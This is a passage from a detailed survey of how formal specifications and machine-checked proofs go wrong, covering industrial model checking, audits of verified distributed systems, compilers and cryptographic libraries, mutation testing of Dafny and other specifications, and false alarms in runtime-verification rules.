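The team translated all 281 English requirements into formulas by hand, usually in a few minutes each, and the model checker verified the final versions in under an hour. Miller and colleagues do not say how many errors the checks exposed, but Miller's slides report "several", some in the model and most of them incorrect requirements. Before these checks, the team had already revised many of the English requirements while building the model, usually to reorganize them but sometimes because they were wrong.

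"Most" may be an overstatement. A failed check shows that a requirement and a model, both written by the same team, disagree, and the engineers then decide which to change. If they relax a correct requirement to fit a faulty design, the next check passes and the error is recorded as one in the requirement.

In a later proof, the team tried to show that pressing the flight director switch always turns the cues on or off, unless a higher-priority event occurs. The proof failed because the model ignores the switch if the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are on. The engineers recorded this as a case in which the system ignores a pilot's input and added an exception to the property, after which the proof succeeded. The proof did not settle whether the switch should stop working in that situation.

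Rockwell Collins went on to check designs for real aircraft. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) reports on the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display manager, and on parts of the flight control software for two similar drones, the first from Lockheed Martin. Miller also reports on the mode logic of the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets.

| System | Properties checked | Errors found | Where the errors were |
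|---|---|---|---|
| FCS 5000 mode logic | Not given | 26 | Early version of the mode logic |
| ADGS-2100 display manager | 563 | 98 | Early design models |
| First drone, redundancy management | 62 | 12 | 2 led to changes in the requirements |
| Second drone, control-surface commands | Not given | 5 | Design |

The model checker found 17 of the 26 errors in the FCS 5000. The system's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of the 17, and would probably have missed one more.

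The number of properties for the ADGS-2100 varies by source. Rockwell Collins' 2012 slides, *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, give 573, and an article by Cofer, Whalen and Miller gives 593, but all three sources give 98 errors. That is about 17 errors per 100 properties on any of the counts. The errors were in the design that the engineers were checking, and several properties can expose the same error or one property can expose several, so this is not a 17% error rate for specifications. None of the sources reports how many properties the engineers had to correct. Rockwell Collins also states that no errors in the display manager had been found in the field. This is useful evidence because a pilot could notice a missing display even if nobody had written a property about it.

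Only the redundancy management study counts requirements errors separately. Of its 12 errors, six were design errors that Lockheed Martin considered too minor to affect flight safety, two led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three came from features not yet implemented. Requirements account for 2 of the 12 errors (17%), or 2 of 8 (25%) if the redundant error and the unfinished features are excluded. Relative to the 62 properties, the figure is 3%. A separate team tested the same software for almost half as long and found no errors, although its tests were not meant to be comprehensive.

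These shares are far below the "most" reported in the flight guidance study, and differences between the projects could explain the gap. The flight guidance team had collected its requirements for the study and set out to improve them. The first drone's software had already been released, so other engineers had worked from its requirements before anyone formalized them. It is hard to conclude more from one small count and the word "most".

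The team could not check the requirements for the second drone's control-surface commands, because those requirements described the behaviour of the software and the aircraft together, and a model of both was too large for the model checker. After consulting the designers, the team instead checked whether the six commands always stayed within certain limits. Violating a limit would reveal a design error, but staying within the limits does not guarantee that the aircraft flies as required. The five errors were all in the design, and no count measures how much the properties checked differed from the original requirements.

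Miller, Whalen and Cofer say that checking even a few properties finds errors, and that checking more finds more. They knew of no measure of whether a set of properties is complete, comparable to those for tests. A model checker examines only the properties that engineers supply, so the Rockwell Collins counts largely exclude missing requirements. Lutz found missing requirements in nearly half of the safety-related errors in which developers had failed to recognise what the software needed to do.

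## Audits of systems that had already been proved correct

A project's own records stop when the proof succeeds. Any remaining specification error goes unnoticed until a user runs into it or someone looks for it. A few research groups have looked for such errors in systems whose developers had already announced a machine-checked proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single server; IronFleet uses the Paxos protocol and Verdi uses Raft. Chapar is a simple database spread over several servers and designed so that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

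The auditors read the code, documentation and specifications and noted the assumptions behind each system. They also ran the servers under a fuzzing tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

The auditors found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools and eleven in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved code to the network, disk and clients. They found none in the protocols, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs.

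One of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's build program accept any code, even code that asserted "false". The program stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, which listed no errors, so it missed a second message about the prover crashing. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

The specification error in Chapar was in a small client program meant to check that anyone who sees a post also sees the photo uploaded before it. In a branch that runs only if the post reads "Uploaded", the program checked that the post, rather than the photo, was not empty. The check could never fail, so it passed vacuously, like many of the properties at IBM.

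### The missing requirement in IronFleet

IronFleet's specification did not require servers to ignore duplicate requests, which can arise when the network delivers a message twice or when a client gets no reply and sends its request again. The servers did ignore duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification.

Suppose a counter stands at 0 and a client asks once for it to go up by 1. The only outcome people want is 1, so I(x) = {1}. A specification that allows the servers to apply the request any number of times also accepts 2, 3 and every higher value, so it is too weak. The auditors confirmed this for IronFleet by combining its specification with that of its example counter and proving, with a machine-checked lemma, that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

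They also built a tool that searches for surviving mutants by disabling random pieces of code. It found equivalent alterations by itself, but the average number of attempts it needed ranged from 18 to 8,015, depending on the function.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not cover duplicates, but not that this was a bug. They said that they had known about it, that their understanding of linearizability (the technical term for behaving like a single server) did not include it, and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code noting the gap. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this protection, though they admit that its absence was "not initially obvious" to them. The original server's code did remove duplicates, so its users were not affected, but a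 later programmer could break this feature and the proof would still succeed.

### Faulty code or wrong assumptions

In all eleven shim bugs, the shim did not behave as the proved code required. Chapar's algorithms, for example, assume a reliable network, but its shim sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request.

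The problem could be a bug in the shim, which failed to provide a reliable network, or an error in the environment assumptions, which described a network that Chapar did not have. Chapar's developers suggested changing either the code, by no longer using UDP or by adding acknowledgements, or the proof's assumptions, by modelling the reordering of packets.

| How the shim bugs count | Specification errors | Share |
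|---|---|---|
| All as faulty unverified code | 2 of 16 | 13% |
| Only the stack overflow as a wrong assumption | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| All as wrong environment assumptions | 13 of 16 | 81% |

If a specification includes its environment assumptions, the last row is arguably the right one, but counting that way is too harsh on several of the proofs. Verdi's shim discarded its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The proof reasonably assumed that saved data survive a crash, and a more careful programmer could have made that true.

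The stack overflow in the middle row is the clearest case of a wrong assumption. When one of Verdi's servers had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while listing the entries the first had missed. The crash happened in code that the Coq proof assistant had generated from proved definitions, not in the shim code. The proof did not cover how much stack memory the function would need.

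### Protocols and compilers

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. It is somewhat fairer to compare the ratio of shim bugs to protocol bugs. The sample contains 46 bugs in communication, recovery and logging, which is roughly the work that the shims do, or almost four for every protocol bug. At that ratio, the eleven shim bugs in the verified systems would come with about three protocol bugs, but the auditors found none.

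Three is a small number to miss, but there is also good reason to expect fewer mistakes in proved code. A mistake there survives only if the specification or the verifier contains another mistake that happens to hide it.

The same pattern had appeared in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011 the developers of Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, published tests of 11 compilers. Fonseca and colleagues count more than 325 bugs found in those tests, including 11 in CompCert. At least six of the CompCert bugs were in an unverified part that prepares the C code for the proved part.

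Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves stack memory and stores the amount as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. CompCert generated this instruction with −44,432. The proof did not rule this out because the model omitted the limit. CompCert's developers had left it out because they assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject any value out of range. It did, so no incorrect program resulted.

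Csmith's developers used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its middle stages, where most optimization happens. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages.

### Amazon's C library

Amazon Web Services (AWS) used the model checker CBMC to verify aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that many of its security products rely on. Each specification is a short C program that sets up the inputs for one function, calls it and checks the result. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 of these proofs to a second model checker, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third tool, KLEE. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) lists seven errors.

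| Location | Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant for byte buffers | Uses the length instead of the capacity | Letting memory allocation fail |
| Helper that compares bytes | Treats an empty string and an empty buffer as different | Letting memory allocation fail |
| Proof for multiplication | Tests whether the sum overflows, not the product | Removing a limit on the inputs |
| Proof for a priority queue | Has "and" instead of "or", so a check never runs | Vacuity detection |
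| Proof for comparing strings | Assumes the wrong kind of string | A compiler warning |
| Stand-in for a deletion function | Does not reduce the number of entries | Using the real function instead |
| Function that tests for zeroed memory | Breaks a rule of the C language | Checking the code as compiled |

The first six errors are in specifications or their helper code. The last is in the library, and Priya and colleagues did not know whether it affected any real program. AWS's proofs had replaced the function containing it with a version written for CBMC, so CBMC never checked the real one.

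The multiplication error shows how a restricted environment can hide a wrong postcondition. The function should report an overflow if the product of two 64-bit numbers is too large to store, but the postcondition tested their sum. To save time, AWS had limited the first number to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong test never failed for those values. It fails for a = b = 2³², where the product is 2⁶⁴, which is just too large, but the sum is only 2³³. SeaHorn was fast enough to check all inputs and found a counterexample.

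Six errors in 169 proofs is 4%, but this understates how many proofs were affected. One of the errors was in the invariant for byte buffers, which many proofs share. If it weakened all 29 proofs about byte buffers, it affected 17% of the 169. There were also more than six errors. The report on the buffer invariant led AWS to review all of its CBMC proofs, and the reviewers found and fixed numerous other problems.

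At least three of the errors had been in place for two years or more. AWS's method called for code review and for reports on which lines each proof exercises. One of these reports showed that the check in the priority queue proof never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it.

### Cryptographic libraries

The most public recent dispute concerns libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, which the messaging app Signal uses. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

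Kobeissi's company describes three of those four in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where "CE Labs" means Cryspen. One is in the specification of a decompression step, which divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it should add half the divisor first:

⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for the matching compression step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The second error was in an encryption formula, which left out a conversion and so added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth, a definition of multiplication that computes x·x instead of x·y.

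The code that runs was correct in all four cases, and the proofs would probably have failed if anyone had run them. But under Cryspen's default build settings, the verifier accepted the relevant modules without checking them. The first three errors are therefore more examples of unfinished verification than of proving the wrong thing.

By contrast, running every proof would not have exposed the multiplication error, because the definition was hidden from the solver, which relied on unproved axioms about multiplication instead. Symbolic Software concludes that proofs built on these axioms are worthless. That seems too strong, since the axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor performs. However, the axioms contradict the written definition, so anything can be proved from the two together.

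Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published its first post about these errors the same day. Whether the four errors refute him depends on whether a module counts as "verified" when nobody has run its proof. Cryspen's documentation listed some of these modules as fully verified. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

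Bhargavan also gives figures for HACL\*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. These are clearer examples of code proved against a wrong specification than anything in libcrux. He says bugs were more common in the unverified C code, although there are only 1,800 lines of it, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified sources.

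Independent testing supports the view that libcrux's verified code is sound. *Roughly one in twelve* compares five implementations of the encryption standard, two of them formally verified, over about 181 million calls. On the operations tested, the two verified libraries always gave the same results as each other and as the other three. Such tests run the compiled code, so they cannot reveal an error in a specification.

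Wrong specifications can have worse effects than they did in libcrux. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) audited a verified implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that proves it. They found errors that led to real vulnerabilities in the code. The formal definition of this secrecy property was deficient, and the other party could recover the secret. The proof that nobody can pass off a false statement was also flawed, and the auditors found an attack that convinces the other party of a false statement.

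### A compression program and the tools beneath it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 audit of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. Another AI agent, which did not know that the code was verified, ran 105 million fuzzing tests on it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

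The runtime bug was in the trusted base, not in a specification. The second bug, in lean-zip's archive reader, is harder to classify. When a 156-byte archive listed a file's size as several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so this can be counted either as a bug in unverified code or, as kirancodes.me puts it, as a missing specification.

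One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that copies its input without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem. Other theorems about lean-zip may rule out such a program, but if they do not, fuzzing for crashes and memory errors would not detect the gap.

Errors in the verifier itself are rarer. Fonseca and colleagues found verifier errors only in surrounding tools. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite a rate of about one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one without anyone noticing. Automated proof search may weaken that argument. According to skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, somebody published an AI-assisted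 "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that made a bogus proof appear as checked.

### Are specifications short enough to check by eye?

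People often defend formal verification by arguing that a specification is much shorter than the program, so people can read it and see whether it is right. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as one reason developers trust their specifications.

The audits only partly support the idea that reading a specification will reveal its errors. Several of the errors were a single wrong word or number in a few lines of text, such as "and" for "or", length for capacity, or x for y. Some lasted for years in projects with expert authors and, at AWS, a code review policy. But Symbolic Software found its first three libcrux errors mainly by careful reading, and it could check each formula against the official encryption standard. Reading seems to work reasonably well when somebody does it with an independent description at hand.

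Omissions are harder to find this way, because a reader of IronFleet's specification would have to think of duplicate requests unprompted. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give similar examples from other systems. The specification of the FSCQ file system did not define which error codes to return, and its description of one operation for saving data differed from what some users expected.

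Often only the final theorem is short. CompCert's theorem takes one sentence to state, but its meaning depends on models of the C language and of each processor, and the 16-bit limit was missing from one of those models. A reader who checked only the theorem could not have noticed the omission.

Like the seL4 developers, MIT recommends using a specification to prove something else, such as the correctness of an application running on the system. A programmer who tried to prove a database correct using only IronFleet's specification would have had trouble when the proof required each update to happen exactly once. Goldweber and colleagues automated more of this work by having software test the specification directly.

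## Experiments that test specifications against programs

An auditor has to think of the behaviour a specification fails to rule out. Mutation testing automates part of that search. A tool makes many small changes to a verified system, reruns the proof after each one, and reports the changes for which the proof still succeeds. Researchers first used the idea in the 1970s to judge test suites. If a program still passes every test after someone plants an error in it, the tests have a gap. Hardware engineers later used mutation testing to look for gaps in formal specifications, and several groups have since tried it on verified software.

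### Changing the program or changing the specification

Ji and Xu illustrate the method with a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Writing v for the input, r for the result and |r| for its length, the postcondition is

for every position i < |r|, r[i] = v[i] + 1.

The function turns [0,1,2] into [1,2,3]. Suppose a tool inserts an instruction that drops the last element, making the result [1,2]. The altered function still verifies, because the postcondition covers only the positions that exist in the result. This surviving mutant shows that the postcondition lacks the clause |r| = |v|.

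Goldweber and colleagues leave the program alone and alter the specification. A program that meets a postcondition also meets any weaker one, so an altered postcondition Q′ is informative only if it rules out something that the original Q allowed. Their tool therefore discards Q′ whenever a solver can show that

Q(x,y) ⇒ Q′(x,y) for all x and y.

It also discards alterations that make the specification vacuous and reruns the full proof with the rest. If the proof succeeds, the program does something more specific than its specification requires. A person then has to decide whether the specification should have required it.

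A deficient sorting postcondition might require only that each element be no larger than the next. Changing "no larger than" to "smaller than" produces a stricter mutant. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the mutant too, so the mutant survives, which suggests a problem with the specification. A correct sorting program fails the mutant on [2,2], so the mutant dies, although the specification is just as deficient. In one of Goldweber and colleagues' trials, which paired a faulty sorting specification with a correct program, none of the 50 mutants survived.

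Specifications are usually shorter than programs, so there are fewer ways to alter them. A solver can often determine which of two formulas is stronger, so researchers can discard uninformative mutants automatically. Altering the program instead has the advantage that people can run the result.

### Tests as a referee

A surviving mutant shows that the specification leaves some behavior open, but not whether its writers intended this. To judge intent, FAST, the tool Ji and Xu built, uses the project's own tests.

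| Proof for the altered program | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | At least one fails | The specification omits something intended |
| Succeeds | All pass, and some run the altered line | The gap is intended |
| Succeeds | All pass, but none runs the altered line | Undecided |
| Fails | All pass | The tests may have a gap |
| Fails | At least one fails | Specification and tests both catch the change |

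The "intended" verdict is the least reliable, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line did. A failed test is better evidence, though a test can require a detail that doesn't matter.

Diem's payment contracts were small enough for FAST to try a random change at each of the 404 places it could alter. Of the 16 survivors, eight failed a test, and each of those revealed a real omission. Four of the eight failed only after the project gained a more thorough automated test setup. The other eight survivors passed every test, but Ji and Xu examined them by hand and found five more omissions, for a total of 13.

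The most serious omission concerned replay attacks, in which someone submits a copy of an old transaction. Diem prevented them by giving each account a sequence number that goes up by 1 after every transaction. FAST changed the 1 to 0, and the program still passed verification. A unit test caught the change because its author had thought to check the number. Another omission, the exchange rate between two of Diem's currencies, had no practical effect at the time because nothing used that rate any more. Ji and Xu count both among the 13 omissions, all of which led to corrections in the specification.

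The three remaining survivors were harmless. Two came from a function that passes along a gas price and a maximum amount of gas, both zero. (Gas is the unit in which a blockchain charges for computation.) The specification and the tests require only that the product of the two be zero, so a mutant that changes one of them to 1 still passes. The last survivor replaced "at least" with "more than" in a condition that determines whether to return 0 or the difference of two numbers. When the numbers are equal, the result is 0 either way. A mutant that behaves the same as the original program is called an equivalent mutant, and no specification could reject it.

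### From 6,772 places to 21 gaps in s2n

Amazon's s2n was too large for this approach because verifying it takes tens of minutes, even though its tests finish in seconds. FAST therefore searched selectively, keeping a mutant and altering it further if it failed verification with fewer errors than its predecessor or with new ones. After 72 hours, it had 348 surviving mutants.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
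| Places where FAST could alter the code | 6,772 |
| Surviving mutants | 348 |
| Survivors examined by hand | 22 |
| Failed a test, confirmed as gaps | 15 |
| Passed because no test ran the altered line, confirmed as gaps | 6 |
| Passed, judged to be an intended gap | 1 |

Ji and Xu gave priority to survivors that had failed a test, and their method uses a failed test to confirm a gap. The 21 out of 22 is therefore not a rate for all 348 survivors.

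Dividing 348 by 6,772 does not give a rate either, because the search favoured alterations that were likely to pass and could try several at the same place. Also, nine of the 22 survivors were in the file for s2n's random-number generator, and a single missing clause could account for more than one of them.

The experiment does show that the specification had many gaps, including some that mattered. One surviving mutant reversed a check that a pointer is not null, so the program would crash if it reached the next condition. Neither the proof nor the tests caught this, although s2n is supposed to be free of memory errors. Another survivor combined two changes to remove a check that a block of memory is valid before the program overwrites it. Either change alone made verification fail, so a tool that tried only single changes would have missed this mutant, though most survivors needed only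 one change.

Specialists in formal methods, not the programmers, wrote the specifications for both Diem and s2n. Their gaps are therefore hard to blame on inexperience.

### Ten errors and three ways of finding them

Goldweber and colleagues used two other techniques besides mutation on their six verified systems, and those techniques found most of the errors.

| Technique | Errors | Where |
|---|---|---|
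| Automatic check of inputs and outputs | 5 | TrueSat (2), AWS Encryption SDK (2), Ethereum 2.0 specification (1) |
| Small proofs about particular cases | 3 | QBFT |
| Altered specifications | 2 | Distributed Validator protocol, daisy-nfsd |

The automatic check, about 300 lines of code, reads a method's postconditions without running a verifier and warns if they ignore the input or leave some or all of the output unconstrained. TrueSat, a program for solving logic problems, had a postcondition that mentioned none of the input. In the other four errors in this group, the output had many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them. In Amazon's encryption library, a method that "encrypts" every message as a single zero byte would have passed verification. The real code appeared to be correct in all five cases.

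The alterations revealed a similar weakness in the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. The specification would accept a server that always returned an error when asked to read a file's attributes or write to a file. The developers already knew about this.

Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of the study's 61 surviving mutants (21%) to be false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, a rate of 52%. The other 36 survivors came from small example specifications, most of which the researchers knew to be wrong. Of the 12 real-system survivors that were not false alarms, six pointed to the two errors in the table, three to a limit on the messages that an attacker can send in the Distributed Validator model, and three to a part of QBFT's network model that nothing else used. The 52% rate is the better guide for someone who wants to try the technique on a finished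 system.

Testing a system took the researchers anywhere from an hour or two to several days of work, even though they were not experts in it. Rerunning proofs took up much of the computing time. One run of the QBFT proof takes about an hour, and testing one part of the attacker model took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

### How QBFT's errors hid one another

The small proofs work like unit tests for a specification. The tester picks an input and an output and claims, for instance, that the sorting postcondition rejects the output [42,500] for the input [42,1,500]. If the verifier cannot prove this, either the claim is false or the verifier needs more help, so the tester tries the opposite claim. If the verifier proves that the postcondition accepts [42,500], the specification is wrong.

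In QBFT, machines approve a block of transactions by signing it, and enough signed approvals make the block final. A machine can propose a block, and one with enough approvals can announce the block as final by sending them with it. The formal model describes what a dishonest machine can do with these messages. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a claim that such a machine could take the approvals out of a proposal and put them into an announcement. The verifier could not prove this but did prove the opposite, so the model excluded something that any real attacker could do.

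When they removed the restriction, the safety proof for the whole protocol failed. Since a failed proof may only be missing a few steps, they also constructed a sequence of events and proved that it violated the safety property. QBFT's developers confirmed the violation.

A second error made the sequence possible. The model allowed a dishonest machine to put honest machines' approvals into a proposal without having received them. This amounts to forging signatures, which the protocol assumes nobody can do. A third error had a similar effect. The function that creates a new block had a specification but no code, and the specification did not restrict the approvals in the block, so even an honest machine could send out a proposal that already contained a full set of approvals.

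In the original model, these false approvals could get into a proposal. The safety property still held because the attacker could not copy them into an announcement, where they would have counted. Correcting only the forgeries would not have exposed this restriction on copying, because a property that holds against an attacker also holds against one with fewer options. Correcting only the restriction broke the proof, which a developer in a hurry might have taken as a reason to restore the restriction.

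Some of the false alarms from mutation led to the tests that found the errors. Eleven of the 13 false alarms came from QBFT's attacker model, and Goldweber and colleagues classed them as harmless because each one only limited the attacker further. But some showed that the proof would go through with no attackers at all, which made the researchers wonder whether the attacker was already too limited.

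### Mutants in 794 Dafny programs

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied mutation on a much larger scale. It used 40 kinds of alteration, ten of them based on mistakes that programmers had corrected in public Dafny projects, to produce 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. The proof still succeeded for 30,459 of the mutants (26%).

Nearly two-thirds of the survivors were in methods with no postcondition of their own, so the 26% figure is not an error rate. Such methods are often small helpers, and their callers' specifications may cover their behaviour. Excluding these methods left 11,035 survivors, too many to examine, so one person spent eight hours on the 284 from 24 randomly selected files.

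| Verdict | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same as the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Points to a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Unclear | 50 | 18% |

The 77 useful mutants pointed to only five weak specifications, each in a different program. In one program, a method inserts a value into a search tree. Its postcondition requires the result to be a valid search tree but does not require it to contain the new value, so returning the old tree unchanged would satisfy it. Language models had written the other four programs for an earlier study, and researchers had already noticed the weakness in three of them.

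Five weak specifications in 24 files is a rate of 21%. With so few files, the true rate for the whole collection could plausibly be from about 9% to 40%. The 24 files contain 79 functions, so the rate per function is 6%. There is one weak specification for every 241 lines of code.

People who use mutation often report the mutation score, which is the share of mutants that fail to verify. It averaged 82% for these programs. Equivalent mutants lower the score even when the specification is not at fault, and a perfect score can also be misleading. Silva and colleagues looked at 324 methods that their other techniques had failed to classify. Of the 72 whose specifications turned out to permit exactly one output, 61 still had surviving mutants. Of the 252 that permitted several outputs, 21 had none. These methods were difficult to classify, but a developer would most want the score to be reliable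 in such cases.

### Two kinds of certificate

Silva and colleagues avoid relying on such scores by requiring evidence that others can check. Their tool, DafnyCert, checks whether a specification is determinate, meaning that it permits only one output per input. The tool looks for one of two certificates. They call the two outcomes "strong" and "weak", but a "weak" specification is not necessarily too weak.

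The certificate for a determinate specification is a short program that calls the method twice on the same input and states that the results are equal. When Dafny checks a call, it ignores the method's code and uses only its precondition P and postcondition Q. It can therefore verify the short program only if

P(x) ∧ Q(x,y₁) ∧ Q(x,y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every input x and all outputs y₁ and y₂. This rules out a second output. The method itself must also verify, which shows that at least one output exists.

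The other certificate is a second program that meets the same specification, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The ladder function's postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. Given a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a climber who can reach 1 unit at a time, the original program correctly returns 462, the number of rungs to add, while the second program returns 0, as it does for every input. Dafny verifies both programs, and anyone can run them to confirm that their outputs differ.

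DafnyCert produced certificates for 3,570 of the 3,910 methods automatically. The researchers wrote four more by hand, and an AI agent produced the remaining 336 for about $90. Dafny and a small checking program accept or reject each certificate, so nobody has to trust the agent. The results still depend on Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the check for preconditions that no input can satisfy may miss some.

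The 3,323 specifications (85%) that permit more than one output come disproportionately from one of the two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Methods | Determinate | More than one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 (89%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 (23%) |

VeriEquivBench supplies 94% of the methods, so the overall figure mostly reflects how that benchmark was built. For each programming problem, VeriEquivBench used a language model to write one specification meant to be strong and another labelled weak. Only the weak ones had to come with code that verifies. Silva and colleagues then excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, which probably removed many of the stronger specifications. The 85% is therefore very weak evidence of what a programmer would write when trying to get a specification right.

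Many of the loose specifications are very loose. In a trial on 491 methods, the full set of alterations exposed more than one possible output for 404. One kind of alteration, which replaces the whole program with default answers such as zero or an empty list, was enough by itself to do this for 73% of the 404. This alteration resembles the "absurd program test" that Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended in 1976, and a developer can try it in a few minutes.

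### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Both benchmarks came with labels that classify specifications as strong or weak, and researchers use such labels to judge other tools. The certificates differ from the labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. Some of these differences are not labeling errors, because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, and a file labeled weak can contain methods with good specifications.

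Silva and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 1,534 files that contain only one method. There the disagreement rises to 22%, mostly over specifications labelled strong. Of the 359 with that label, 252 (70%) permit more than one output. Of the 1,175 labelled weak, 88 (7%) are determinate. Two of the researchers compared ten of those 88 with the original problems and found that all ten were correct but mislabelled. In five of the ten cases, the version labelled strong for the same problem had no postcondition.

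People assigned the labels in Dafny-Synthesis, and they did better. Of the 218 labels, 20 (9%) conflict with the certificates. In 19 of these, the label was "strong" but the specification permits several outputs. In the other case, the specification permits only one behaviour, but the label "weak" was still justified because that behaviour is not what the task asked for, which a certificate cannot detect.

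The 19 cases are not necessarily labeling mistakes either, because the human labels record whether a specification captures the task, and some tasks have several acceptable answers. If a task has only one acceptable answer, the certificate proves that the label is wrong.

### When a gap does no harm

The two Dafny benchmarks contain short, self-contained exercises. MutDafny's collection is broader, but it also includes examples by people learning the language. Only 51 of its 794 files come from two well-known industrial projects, so a random sample of 24 would contain one or two of them. The five weak specifications found there are therefore not evidence about industrial Dafny. The studies of Diem, s2n and the six systems in *IronSpec* are more relevant to practice, but there are few of them, and none measured what share of all the specifications was sound.

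A gap in a benchmark exercise also has different effects from one in a product, because nobody depends on code like the ladder function. In a larger system, another part of the specification may close the gap, or the unconstrained value may not matter. One of the false alarms in daisy-nfsd concerned a variable that exists only for the proof and has no effect on the running server. The developers agreed that it was safe to leave the variable unconstrained, but said this had not been immediately obvious.

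A postcondition that is too weak does no immediate damage if the code is correct, as with Diem's sequence numbers and IronFleet's duplicate requests. It becomes dangerous when someone later changes the code, or relies on the specification without reading the code. A wrong environment assumption, like QBFT's restriction on copying, is more urgent. Attackers do not have to obey it, so the guarantee may already be false.

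### Specifications that forbid correct behaviour

Mutation mostly finds specifications that are too weak. The best evidence on specifications that are too strong comes from runtime verification, in which a tool monitors a running program and reports any step that breaks a formal rule. This requires no proof, so no one has to reconcile the rules with working code beforehand.

In *How Good Are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) collected 182 rules for using Java's standard libraries correctly, which other researchers had written by hand from the official documentation, and added 17 rules that a program had inferred from recordings of software in use. They checked the rules while running the tests of 200 open-source projects, then examined a selection of the violations to see whether the code was at fault.

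| Rules | Violations examined | Too hard to judge | Real bugs | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 652 | 12 | 110 | 530 | 82.81% |
| Inferred automatically | 200 | 10 | 4 | 186 | 97.89% |

The rates exclude cases that were too hard to judge, so they are shares of 640 and 190 violations. They may be slightly low because the researchers counted some doubtful cases as bugs. For example, the developers of one date and time library accepted a correction but said they were not convinced it was necessary.

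The rule that produced the most false alarms concerns iterators, which step through a collection one element at a time. It requires a program to check whether there is a next element before fetching it. This prevents a real error, but the rule also forbids safe alternatives, such as checking that the collection is not empty and then fetching the first element. Of the 154 violations the researchers could judge, 150 were false alarms. According to Legunsen and colleagues, this rule was the standard example in research papers on the subject.

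Another rule forbids changing a map (a table of keys and values) while stepping through it. In Java, adding a key while doing so causes an error, but replacing the value of an existing key does not. Other developers of the monitoring tool, when asked about the rule, told Legunsen and colleagues that a simple rule is easier to write and that users can sort out the false alarms themselves.

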